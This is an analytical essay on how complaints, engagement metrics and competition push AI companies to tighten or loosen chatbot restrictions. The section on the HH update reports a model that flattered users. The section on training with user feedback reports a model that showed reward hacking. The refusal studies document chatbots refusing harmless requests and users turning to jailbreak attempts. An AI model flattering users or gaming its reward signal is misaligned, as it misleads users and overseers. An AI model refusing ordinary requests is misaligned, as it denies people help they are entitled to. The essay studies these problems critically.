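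Keeman and Keeman (2026) offer a partial test in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They ran GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini (a small model of the next generation) and one other model through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each, and an automated judge scored every reply from 1 to 10. GPT-4o averaged 8.41 at detecting a crisis, compared with 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. The gap was much wider at some points. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-4o did better at avoiding risky advice, scoring 9.70 against GPT-5-mini's 9.28.

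By these measures, the paying users who got GPT-4o back regained a model that was worse at noticing danger but somewhat more careful about what it recommended. The two models' scores for empathy, the quality users said had gone missing, did not differ significantly, but the typical score was 9 out of 10 for every model, which left little room to detect a difference. The experiment did not include GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, so it cannot show whether OpenAI gave up any safety to make them warmer.

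### What the campaigners wanted

Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a language model to classify them. About 40% of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count toward two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
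|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personalized help and shared history | 11% |

Many campaigners were attached to the model, but they often made other arguments, and most did not ask for weaker safeguards. Campaigners asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility in 46% of the posts that made a demand, and asked for access to the model in 42%. In about 21%, they objected to changes in the model's behavior, including those caused by routing and safety mechanisms. This last category is the closest to a demand for loosening, and it makes up 10% of all the posts that could be classified. These percentages are approximate. Wu had checked the classification of reasons against a human reader's on only 200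 posts, with moderate agreement, and had not yet checked the classification of demands.

For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), two researchers read all 1,482 English posts that carried the protest's hashtag between August 6 and 14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% expressed practical dependence on it, for instance in creative work. Attachment may have been more common in other languages. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts, compared with 38% of the English ones. The sample is small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

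How OpenAI made the change may have mattered as much as the change itself. In Lai's sample, posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than others to use the language of rights (28% versus 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. This is only an association between phrases, but it suggests that some of the anger was about having no say. A company might meet less resistance if it gave notice before tightening a restriction and kept both versions available for a time.

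Lai also explains why these users protested instead of leaving. Many thought of their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so a rival's chatbot could not replace it. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. In Hirschman's terms, exit was useless to them, so they had to rely on voice. They directed 39% of the replies in the sample to the account of Altman, who had the power to decide.

Posting was concentrated, at least in that first week. Of the 381 accounts Lai counted, the ten most active wrote 416 posts, which was 28% of the total and twice as many as came from the 208 accounts that posted only once. A manager who judged the mood by scrolling through the hashtag would have seen a disproportionate number of posts from those ten. However, the accounts that posted once made up more than half of all accounts, so the protest was not just the work of a few obsessive users. Wu's larger collection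 averages about ten posts per account, but that average doesn't show how evenly the posts were distributed.

Posts under a hashtag are a poor sample of users because people chose to join the campaign, and those who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. Even 6,270 accounts are only about one for every 128,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. The studies can show what the campaigners said and roughly how many there were, but not how many silent users agreed.

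Naito concludes more generally that users' attachment makes later safety changes commercially and politically difficult. A developer can change a new chatbot's manner fairly easily, but the same change becomes hard once many people treat the chatbot as a friend. If this is right, the best time to tighten restrictions is before release or soon after.

Users who are attached to a product resist loosening as well as tightening, because they want to keep what they are used to. When OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering in April 2025, its most vocal users objected to the flattery, demanding the opposite of what the Keep4o campaign later wanted. Attachment leads users to oppose tightening mainly when a product has already been warm or permissive long enough for them to rely on it in their daily lives.

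### When the people who complain are also the people at risk

Wilson's table rests on the assumption that a policy burdens one group and benefits another. With limits on a chatbot's warmth, however, the user who misses the old model most could also be the one the new limits protect.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a relevant experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In it, 981 people used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use" (excessive or compulsive use).

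Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialized less, depended more on the chatbot and showed more problematic use. This held after the researchers accounted for each person's starting scores. In a companion analysis, Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total time spent with the chatbot. The heaviest users showed clear declines in socializing and increases in dependence and problematic use.

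The experiment does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose life was getting worse may have talked more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot. Most of the 2,539 people recruited did not finish, and those who did may differ from those who dropped out. The average participant spent about five minutes a day with ChatGPT, and even the heaviest user spent 28, far less than the many hours a day in some of the cases that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe.

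These studies also don't show that the heavy users who fared badly are the same people who protest. Wu and Lai could see what people posted, but not how much they used ChatGPT or how they were doing. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15% of users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people, nearly 200 times the number of accounts in Wu's collection. Most attached users evidently never joined the campaign, and those who did may have been unusually confident or well connected.

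Still, the overlap is plausible, since attachment was the most common reason in Wu's data and heavy use went with dependence in the experiment. If it is real, a company that follows complaints will predictably give too little weight to harm to attached users. An attached user who finds the new model cold tells the company the same day. If the old model is slowly isolating her, she may not notice, and the company is even less likely to. In the threshold model's terms, most of the cost of restricting her reaches the developer, but little of the cost of harming her does, even though she bears both. The company can reasonably infer from her complaint that she dislikes the restriction, but it can infer little about whether the restriction is good for her.

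In about 13% of the posts that made a demand, campaigners objected to the stigma against people like them, including descriptions of them as addicted or delusional. An adult may reasonably value a companion that an outside observer thinks unhealthy, and a company that treats every protest as a symptom can't learn from protests that it has made a mistake. Losing the model could also harm users. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, compared it to losing a relationship and said that some people had relied on GPT-4o as a support system. A restriction that is justified in the long run can therefore still hurt the people it protects if the company imposes it suddenly.

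Complaints alone cannot show which of these accounts is right. A developer would have to measure how its users, including those who never write in, are doing before and after a change. The experiment with MIT shows that this is possible, but it took a month and almost a thousand participants, whereas a developer can read the posts under a hashtag in an afternoon.

### The majority in favor of regulation

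Most Americans say they want more control over AI, so if pressure depended only on how many people held each view, it would favor tightening. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Of the 1,007 likely voters interviewed in June for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and it made respondents choose between two options, which tends to make majorities look firmer than they are. But Annenberg's result also suggests that most Americans want more regulation.

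These answers do not show that people want their own chatbot to refuse more. Someone can favor an off switch for a dangerous system and still be annoyed when ChatGPT will not discuss her medication. People also have doubts about who would write the rules. In FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), a poll by a free-speech group, 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, and the same share were at least somewhat concerned about the government regulating it.

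How much people care is harder to establish than what they favor. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters called AI regulation extremely urgent and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But respondents can call an issue urgent without having to act on it, and the question itself brings the issue to mind. A better test is whether people raise it unprompted. According to AI Directory's *AI worries rising not top midterm issue yet*, a brief summary of other outlets' reporting, experts said AI was not yet among the issues voters brought up first.

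Olson's theory predicts this of a large group whose members each have little at stake. They will give a pollster their opinion, but few will spend an evening pressing OpenAI to keep a safeguard. Elections partly solve this problem because voting takes little effort and a mildly concerned voter counts as much as a furious one, but a company's users have no equivalent. When OpenAI was deciding whether to bring GPT-4o back, it heard from the people who wanted the model, while the majority in these polls had no occasion to give their view.

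## Engagement metrics

Most users never write to an AI company, so it learns more about them from their behavior than from complaints. It can measure how many people come back the next day, how long they stay and which answers they rate well. These metrics include people who would never join a campaign, but they cover only what people do with the product, usually over days or weeks.

### What product teams measure

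In an A/B test, a company gives a new version of its product to a random sample of users and leaves another group on the current version. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference between them that is too large to be luck must come from the new version. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how developers made a chatbot more engaging, reports such tests for every model update. The developers judged success mainly by breadth (roughly the share of users active in a given period) and depth (how much active users use the chatbot). They also tracked the percentage of answers that wrongly refused a normal request.

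Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that measuring usage was controversial inside OpenAI when the company began doing it systematically in early 2023. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates, the shares of users who come back within a day or a week, had become an important yardstick. OpenAI's spokeswoman said people return because ChatGPT is useful to them, which is probably true of most everyday use.

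Users can also rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or pick the better of two answers shown side by side. A company can use these ratings to compare finished versions of a model, or it can use them in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If one of those signals reflects user approval, the model learns to write answers that users approve of.

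Tests on a large product can detect very small effects. *SERM* (2026), a paper about a search engine, reports that a new model raised the share of users who returned within 14 days by 0.0359%, or about one in 2,800. The difference was statistically significant.

### How a test comes to favor the more permissive version

Suppose each of the million requests in the earlier example opens a separate conversation. The stricter classifier blocks 10,098 of them and the looser one about 1,090. If a refusal makes a user 10 percentage points less likely to send another message, the looser classifier keeps about 900 more conversations going, a gain of 0.09 percentage points in the share that continue. If half of all conversations normally continue, a team comparing the two classifiers would need roughly five million conversations in each group to detect that gain reliably. With 800 million weekly users,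 OpenAI could have run that test within days.

The looser version also answers nine more harmful requests per million. No number on the team's dashboard gets worse, because those nine users got what they asked for and may give the answer a thumbs-up. Any harm comes later and may fall on someone who has never used the product. The team therefore sees a small, well-measured gain and no loss, however much harm the nine answers do.

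Companies do not choose model versions by metrics alone. At OpenAI, a candidate has to pass safety checks before the A/B test, but these checks can only disqualify it for faults they cover. If the team then picks the candidate with the best metrics, it will tend to pick the most permissive or agreeable of those that passed.

Repeated tests can also produce drift. Each test compares a new version with the current one, so a team could accept ten updates in a row, each slightly more agreeable than the last, without ever comparing the tenth with the original. The threshold model included no reason for a developer's choices to keep changing after release, and a baseline that moves with every update could be one.

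Teams can improve engagement metrics by loosening a restriction or by making its classifier more accurate. A more accurate classifier can keep just as many conversations going without reducing safety, but building one takes more work than raising the blocking threshold, and the team gets equal credit for either change.

A company could in principle test a refusal policy separately from other changes to a model. Kireyev points out that this would mean deliberately answering risky requests the company would otherwise refuse, which is ethically awkward. When a company tests a whole model instead, any change in refusals comes with changes in tone and ability, and the results do not show which of these changes users liked.

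### The HH update

For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI's engineers built many versions and A/B tested a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations with some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back daily when using it.

The warning that the update felt off came from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which had reviewed it informally in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, during hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created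 a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI overruled a fairly precise objection. In both accounts, OpenAI went ahead because of the good test results, and it finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25.

Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to revert to a version from late March that staff called GG.

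OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's rules for the model already discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process included no test for it, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

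The A/B test favored HH, but the most vocal users hated it and got their way within days. An argument that counts both complaints and metrics as pressures toward loosening cannot account for this case.

The conflict may arise because people judge a single answer differently from a month of answers. A user may enjoy each compliment and still tire of a chatbot that compliments everything. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which supports this explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Alternatively, most users may have liked HH and the vocal ones may have been unusual, but OpenAI rolled it back too soon for anyone to find out.

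The rollback only partly solved the problem. Altman wrote afterwards that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI restored GG anyway to keep its gains over earlier versions in math, science and coding. After a few days of obvious flattery, users had a less obvious version of it until GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. These cases may not all have involved GG, and the chatbot may not have caused the crises. But the absurd replies spread publicly within hours, while OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. This contrast in timing fits the claim that companies correct visible faults sooner than hidden ones.

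### Training on approval

HH was an extreme result of a method that OpenAI already used. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, describe the method, which staff called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT asked users millions of times a day to choose between two answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this training improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers to the same question.

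One person who worked on the model described the resulting rise in daily users as a "'wow' bump". OpenAI has not published the figures, so the size of the increase is not publicly known. According to Schechner and colleagues, some employees had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them because users liked the results.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a clearer measurement of the effects of such training, from an A/B test on another chat product. The test compared the existing model with two versions trained to earn "Love" reactions, one with a moderate weight on that goal and one with a heavy weight. The moderate version received 9.7% more Love reactions than the existing model, and the heavily weighted version received 28% more. The heavily weighted version also showed visible reward hacking, raising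 its score in ways its designers did not intend. The increases were greatest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users are probably most open to emotional influence.

### How users judge a refusal

Flattery and refusal are separate behaviors, so the evidence on HH does not show that users also prefer a model that refuses less. Pasch (2025) studied this in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, using 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, as LM Arena was then called. In each comparison, a user sent one prompt, received answers from two models, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Pasch trained a classifier to separate ethical refusals from technical ones, such as those due to having no access to current prices. It sorted 88% of a test set correctly.

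| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers. Users were more forgiving of technical refusals, which also left them without an answer, so they evidently objected to more than the missing answer. The 38% win rate for answers with disclaimers is inflated because some of them competed with outright refusals. Against ordinary answers, they won 27% of the time.

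Pasch also ran the prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags requests that may be unsafe. Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons on flagged prompts and 7% on the others, so users were slightly more tolerant of a refusal that had an obvious reason. But 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to unflagged prompts, such as requests for lighthearted jokes or help with cheating in a video game. Much of the penalty therefore probably comes from refusals of harmless requests.

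These votes overstate how much refusals hurt a company in ordinary use. An Arena user sees the refusal next to another model's attempt, whereas a ChatGPT user normally sees only the refusal. Arena users also chose to visit a site for testing chatbots, and may have been probing for limits. Only the person who made the request votes, so the votes leave out other people whom refusing a dangerous request protected.

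The effect on a model's overall ranking is also modest. After adjusting for factors including the models involved and answer length, Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points. Such refusals made up 2.7% of all answers, so a typical model that replaced them all with ordinary answers would raise its overall win rate by about one percentage point, which may still matter to a company competing for first place.

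### What users do after a refusal

Kireyev measured users' behavior instead of their votes. Language models' output is partly random, so the same request can be refused in one conversation and answered in another, and the two can be compared. For example, ten conversations opened with an identical request for a story in which a character from the Disney film *Encanto* hypnotizes her cousin into acting like a dog. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once. Which users were refused was largely a matter of chance, as in an unplanned A/B test.

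Because identical prompts are too rare to support the whole analysis, Kireyev also compared closely similar prompts, controlling for each prompt's meaning and risk score. The analysis measured whether the user sent another message after the model's first answer. It excluded prompts with practically no risk because models seldom refuse them.

People who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the chatbot does. Users of Koala-13b, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. When Kireyev adjusted for this tendency, the difference shrank to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

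The data came from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and covered 15 models in 19 pairings of a model with a set of conversations. Thirteen pairings allowed a precise estimate. Refusals clearly reduced the chance of the user sending another message in seven of those and had no distinguishable effect in the other six. The table shows the seven, followed by the newest model in the study.

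| Model | When the conversations took place | Change in the chance of another message (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | April–June 2023 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| Vicuna-33b | April–August 2023 | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | April–August 2023 | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | November 2023–March 2024 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
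| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | January–May 2024 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | August–October 2024 | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| GPT-4o, mostly riskier traffic | August–November 2024 | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April–July 2025 | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |

Only 36 to 41% of users sent another message after the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered, so the larger losses, such as a 13-point drop, are substantial relative to that rate.

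The result depends on the assumption that, among prompts with the same meaning and risk score, only chance determines which ones the model refused. This could fail if, for example, the adjustment missed signs of a jailbreak. A model may be more likely to refuse a user who is trying to trick it, and that user may also be more likely to keep trying, which would make refusals appear to reduce engagement less than they do. Kireyev calculated that, in six of the 13 cases, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the estimate.

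The age of the models is a bigger reason for caution. The largest losses come from 2023 and early 2024, and the newest model shows almost none. Refusals may have become less irritating, or users may have grown used to them. The populations also differ. GPT-4.1-mini's conversations came from only about 1,000 users, and 96% were from users who had more than one conversation. Such differences can affect the results, as GPT-4o lost 7.6 points with one group of conversations and 2.9 with another. The 17-point figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for a chatbot of late 2026.

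Users may keep writing after a refusal even when they are dissatisfied. Kireyev used an automated judge to classify what users wrote after a refusal. Of the non-empty messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% tried jailbreak tactics. A metric that counts messages would record these frustrated users as engaged, so drop-off probably understates how much users dislike refusals.

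How a model refuses also matters. The November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo lost 16.6 points when its refusals were short and 9.6 when they were long. Pasch also found that users rated longer ethical refusals more favorably. Neither study randomized refusal length, but both suggest that a company could recover some lost engagement by explaining its refusals, without answering more requests.

### Whether people return to a chatbot that flatters them

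Several experiments have tested whether people like flattery from a chatbot, and most found that they do. In two studies for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who received sycophantic answers trusted the model more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it had understood them best or was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice.

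However, people may like a chatbot less without using it less. In the user studies for *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective chatbot lower on respect than the ordinary and sycophantic ones. But they talked to it just as much, averaging 3.57 exchanges per discussion, compared with 3.28 for the most sycophantic version. In this experiment, a company would have had a reason to choose flattery if it asked for ratings, but not if it measured the length of conversations.

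Some users also dislike flattery once they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some found it annoying and said they could no longer trust its evaluations, while others valued it as emotional support. Only about 1.3% of the discussions reported a problem with trust, but users who never notice the flattery wouldn't report one.

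These experiments measured short conversations or stated intentions. The evidence that real users came back more often comes from OpenAI's test of HH, which is known only through employees' accounts. That test lasted long enough to show a difference in daily returns, but perhaps not long enough to show whether people would tire of HH.

### From an abandoned conversation to a lost customer

A user who stops after a refusal may come back the next day with a different question. Kireyev measured drop-off within a conversation and says this differs from losing the customer. Both collections also came from free research sites, where users had no subscription to cancel.

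Kireyev cites a 2020 study in which Chi-Hsun Li and colleagues found that about 45% of long-term abandonments of a banking chatbot came after a single failure to make progress. This suggests that such failures drive users away, but some of those users would have left anyway. Bank customers can also call the bank, so they may give up on its chatbot more readily than ChatGPT users would.

ChatGPT's growth figures are also inconclusive. The Information reports that growth began to slow with the release of GPT-5, which users found colder than GPT-4o and less of an advance than they had hoped. OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth picked up again with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were warmer but also better at workplace tasks. Tone and ability changed together both times, so the figures cannot separate their effects. ChatGPT also kept growing despite the slowdown, reaching a record 910 million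 weekly users.

OpenAI missed its target of one billion users by the end of 2025, and the rate at which subscribers cancel "remains a challenge", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Neither report says how many people left because of a refusal. OpenAI may know from its own records, but no public evidence connects an individual refusal to a cancelled subscription.

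The pressure may depend more on how managers think engagement relates to cancellations than on how it actually does. A drop in engagement appears within days, while a cancellation may come months later and have many causes. A manager who has to choose a version this week will probably rely on engagement and assume that it predicts cancellations.

### From a falling metric to a looser chatbot

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" at OpenAI. He told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. The announcement linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

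Around the same time, OpenAI relaxed some restrictions, letting users choose a friendlier personality and announcing plans to allow adult content. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* also discusses these events together. The timing suggests a connection, and in his message Turley, the head of the product, blamed weak engagement partly on the safer model. But the published parts of the memo contain no instruction to loosen restrictions. Altman's stated reason for the changes was the company's progress on mental health.

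OpenAI was also tightening restrictions. That same month it said it had changed GPT-5 so that 65% fewer answers fell short of the company's rules on mental health. Schechner and colleagues report that it had declared an earlier code orange in the spring, over sycophancy rather than slow growth, and had put more resources into fixing the problem.

In December, Altman sent a "code red" memo calling for "better use of user signals" and for first place on rankings such as LM Arena. This was a return to the kind of training data that OpenAI had blamed for HH. The company said it had since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review and extensive testing. After the April episode, OpenAI had therefore added safeguards around the metric but continued to pursue it.

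Loosening refusals would probably have done little toward the 5% goal. In the worked example, cutting mistaken blocks by 90% raised the share of conversations that continued by only 0.09 percentage points. Daily users are a different measure, and a few frustrated professionals may be worth more to a company than the same number of typical users. But most people rarely run into a refusal, while a change in personality affects every conversation. Product-wide metrics are therefore likely to create more pressure to make a model warm and agreeable than to loosen limits that few users meet, such as those on pathogens. The pressure to loosen content rules could be much stronger in a companion app or a security tool, where refusals are common.

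*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared a range of models on two measures, one of which was a rating from "very critical" to "very flattering", and found no substantial trend toward greater sycophancy over time. This is evidence against the idea that engagement metrics alone have produced a steady drift toward flattery. It does not rule out pressure from those metrics, since companies may have been correcting for it, as OpenAI did after HH.

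## Competitors and users who switch

A user who is tired of refusals can also switch to another chatbot instead of complaining, and can do so without cancelling anything. If ChatGPT refuses to write a violent scene for a novel, the user can get the scene from another chatbot and return to ChatGPT for the next chapter, so OpenAI loses only that conversation.

The threat of losing customers depends on switching costs, which are whatever a customer gives up or has to redo by leaving. A chatbot user may have years of conversations, saved preferences and uploaded files with one company. A rival can import her history so she loses less, offer a discount to make up for what she loses, or advertise that its chatbot refuses less. Only the advertisement gives the first company a direct reason to loosen its restrictions, since the obvious reply to a discount is a lower price. But an import tool makes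 leaving easier for every dissatisfied user, including those who want to leave because of refusals.

### Where users go

In June 2026, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants. The last column of the table is the number of each chatbot's main users divided by the number of people who had used it in the past month.

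| Chatbot | Used it in the past month | Main chatbot | Main users as a share of all its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% | 33% |
| Claude | 34% | 7% | 21% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 35% | 4% | 12% |
| Grok (xAI) | 20% | 2% | 9% |

Four in five users had tried a second assistant, and about 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task. Claude was the main choice for 33% of coding tasks, although few people used it for most things.

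Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a rough test of whether permissiveness wins customers. TechSpot says it is famous for its "Spicy mode" and looser guardrails. A fifth of users had used it in the past month, but only about one in fifty used it as their main chatbot. If refusals were driving many people away from ChatGPT permanently, more of them should have settled on Grok. Grok may have been worse in other ways, though, and Zou did not ask about refusals.

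Other evidence suggests that users choose mostly on ability. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used votes from LM Arena to estimate how much more chatbots were worth to users in July 2025 than a year earlier. More intelligent models accounted for 61% of the gain for the average user and 71% for coding. Tone, readability and formatting mattered more when people wanted practical advice. A company losing customers will therefore usually gain more from making its model more capable than from loosening its restrictions.

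The threat of exit is probably greatest from companion apps and role-play sites that rent a model from a larger developer. As Kireyev points out, these businesses receive a lot of risky content from users and cannot adjust the model's refusals. They can change suppliers, but doing so also changes the model's ability, style, speed and price, so a supplier that loses such a customer may not be able to tell whether refusals were the reason.

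### What rivals have offered

Some AI companies used permissiveness as a selling point in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 xAI gave Grok a "companion mode" whose characters included Ani, a highly sexualized anime persona, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*. OpenAI responded to the same demand by planning to allow erotica, but later shelved the plan.

Other companies attracted or kept users in ways that had little to do with refusals. Microsoft reaches many Copilot users through employers and schools. In Zou's survey, 20% of Copilot's users had a paid plan from work or school, and 8% had bought one themselves. When OpenAI returned GPT-4o to its subscribers in August 2025, it was trying to keep customers by restoring a familiar tone, not by weakening content rules.

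Zou also asked respondents to choose between hypothetical plans that differed in price and in what the company did with their conversations. Judging by their choices, they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. They gave price as the main reason for 38% of their choices. People often spend less in practice than such experiments suggest, but a rival could plausibly win customers with a discount or a privacy promise without changing what its AI refuses to do. A promise that nobody will read users' conversations might still weaken restrictions indirectly by making misuse harder to investigate.

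### A game with two firms

Even a modest number of switching customers can matter if each company fears that the other will loosen first. Suppose firms A and B each earn $50 million a year and apply the same restriction. If only one firm loosens it, that firm takes customers worth $15 million a year from the other. Loosening costs a firm $5 million a year in expected lawsuits and damage to its reputation. The table shows each firm's yearly earnings in millions of dollars.

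| | B keeps the restriction | B loosens it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the restriction** | A 50, B 50 | A 35, B 60 |
| **A loosens it** | A 60, B 35 | A 45, B 45 |

If B keeps the restriction, A earns 60 by loosening and 50 by keeping it. If B loosens, A earns 45 by loosening and 35 by keeping the restriction. A therefore earns more by loosening whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both loosen, no customers switch, and each earns 5 less than if both had kept the restriction.

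This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of how AI models behave in such games, defines it by the order of the payoffs. A player does best by defecting alone, next best if both cooperate, worse if both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. Here these payoffs are 60, 50, 45 and 35.

The result depends on two of the invented numbers. A firm loosens when the customers it would win, or avoid losing, are worth more than the cost of loosening. With a cost of 20 instead of 5, neither firm would loosen, whatever its rival did.

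### When the firms do something else

The next table lists variations of the basic game, each with one assumption changed. An outcome is stable if neither firm would gain by changing its policy alone.

| Assumption | Both keep the restriction | One loosens alone: its earnings / its rival's | Both loosen | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 50 each | 60 / 35 | 45 each | Both loosen |
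| Customers worth 12 prefer the stricter firm | 50 each | 48 / 47 | 45 each | Both keep it |
| Each loosening costs both firms 4 | 50 each | 56 / 31 | 37 each | Both loosen |
| Each loosening costs both firms 12 | 50 each | 48 / 23 | 21 each | Both keep it |
| One loosening costs both firms 12, and a second adds nothing | 50 each | 48 / 23 | 33 each | Both keep it, or both loosen |
| Some customers accept only one kind of chatbot | 50 each | 55 / 60 | 45 each | One firm of each kind |

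Some customers, such as schools, banks and parents, may pay for restrictions. If a firm loosens its restrictions while its competitors don't, and it wins customers worth 15 but loses others worth 12, its net gain of 3 does not cover the 5 that loosening costs. With these numbers, the firm does better by keeping its restrictions once the customers who prefer them are worth more than 10. Those customers need not outnumber the ones who want fewer refusals.

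An incident can also hurt both firms, for example if one chatbot's part in a death leads legislators to regulate the whole industry. Suppose each loosening adds a 4% chance of an incident that would cost each firm $100 million, an expected loss of $4 million each. A firm still loosens, because it gains $10 million before this loss and ignores the $4 million its rival loses. Both firms therefore loosen and end up with $37 million each, less than in the basic game. A shared danger produces restraint only if a firm's own expected loss from loosening exceeds its gain. At a 12% chance, the expected loss is $12 million, so both firms keep the restriction.

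If a single permissive chatbot is enough to cause the incident, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A firm that expects its rival to stay strict earns 50 by staying strict and 48 by loosening. If it expects its rival to loosen, it will bear the incident's cost anyway, so it may as well loosen too and keep its customers. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, and Cobben and colleagues use it to represent the adoption of safe practices. In a Stag Hunt, a firm that makes a believable promise to stay strict gives its rival a reason to do the same, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma the rival learns only that it can take the firm's customers by loosening.

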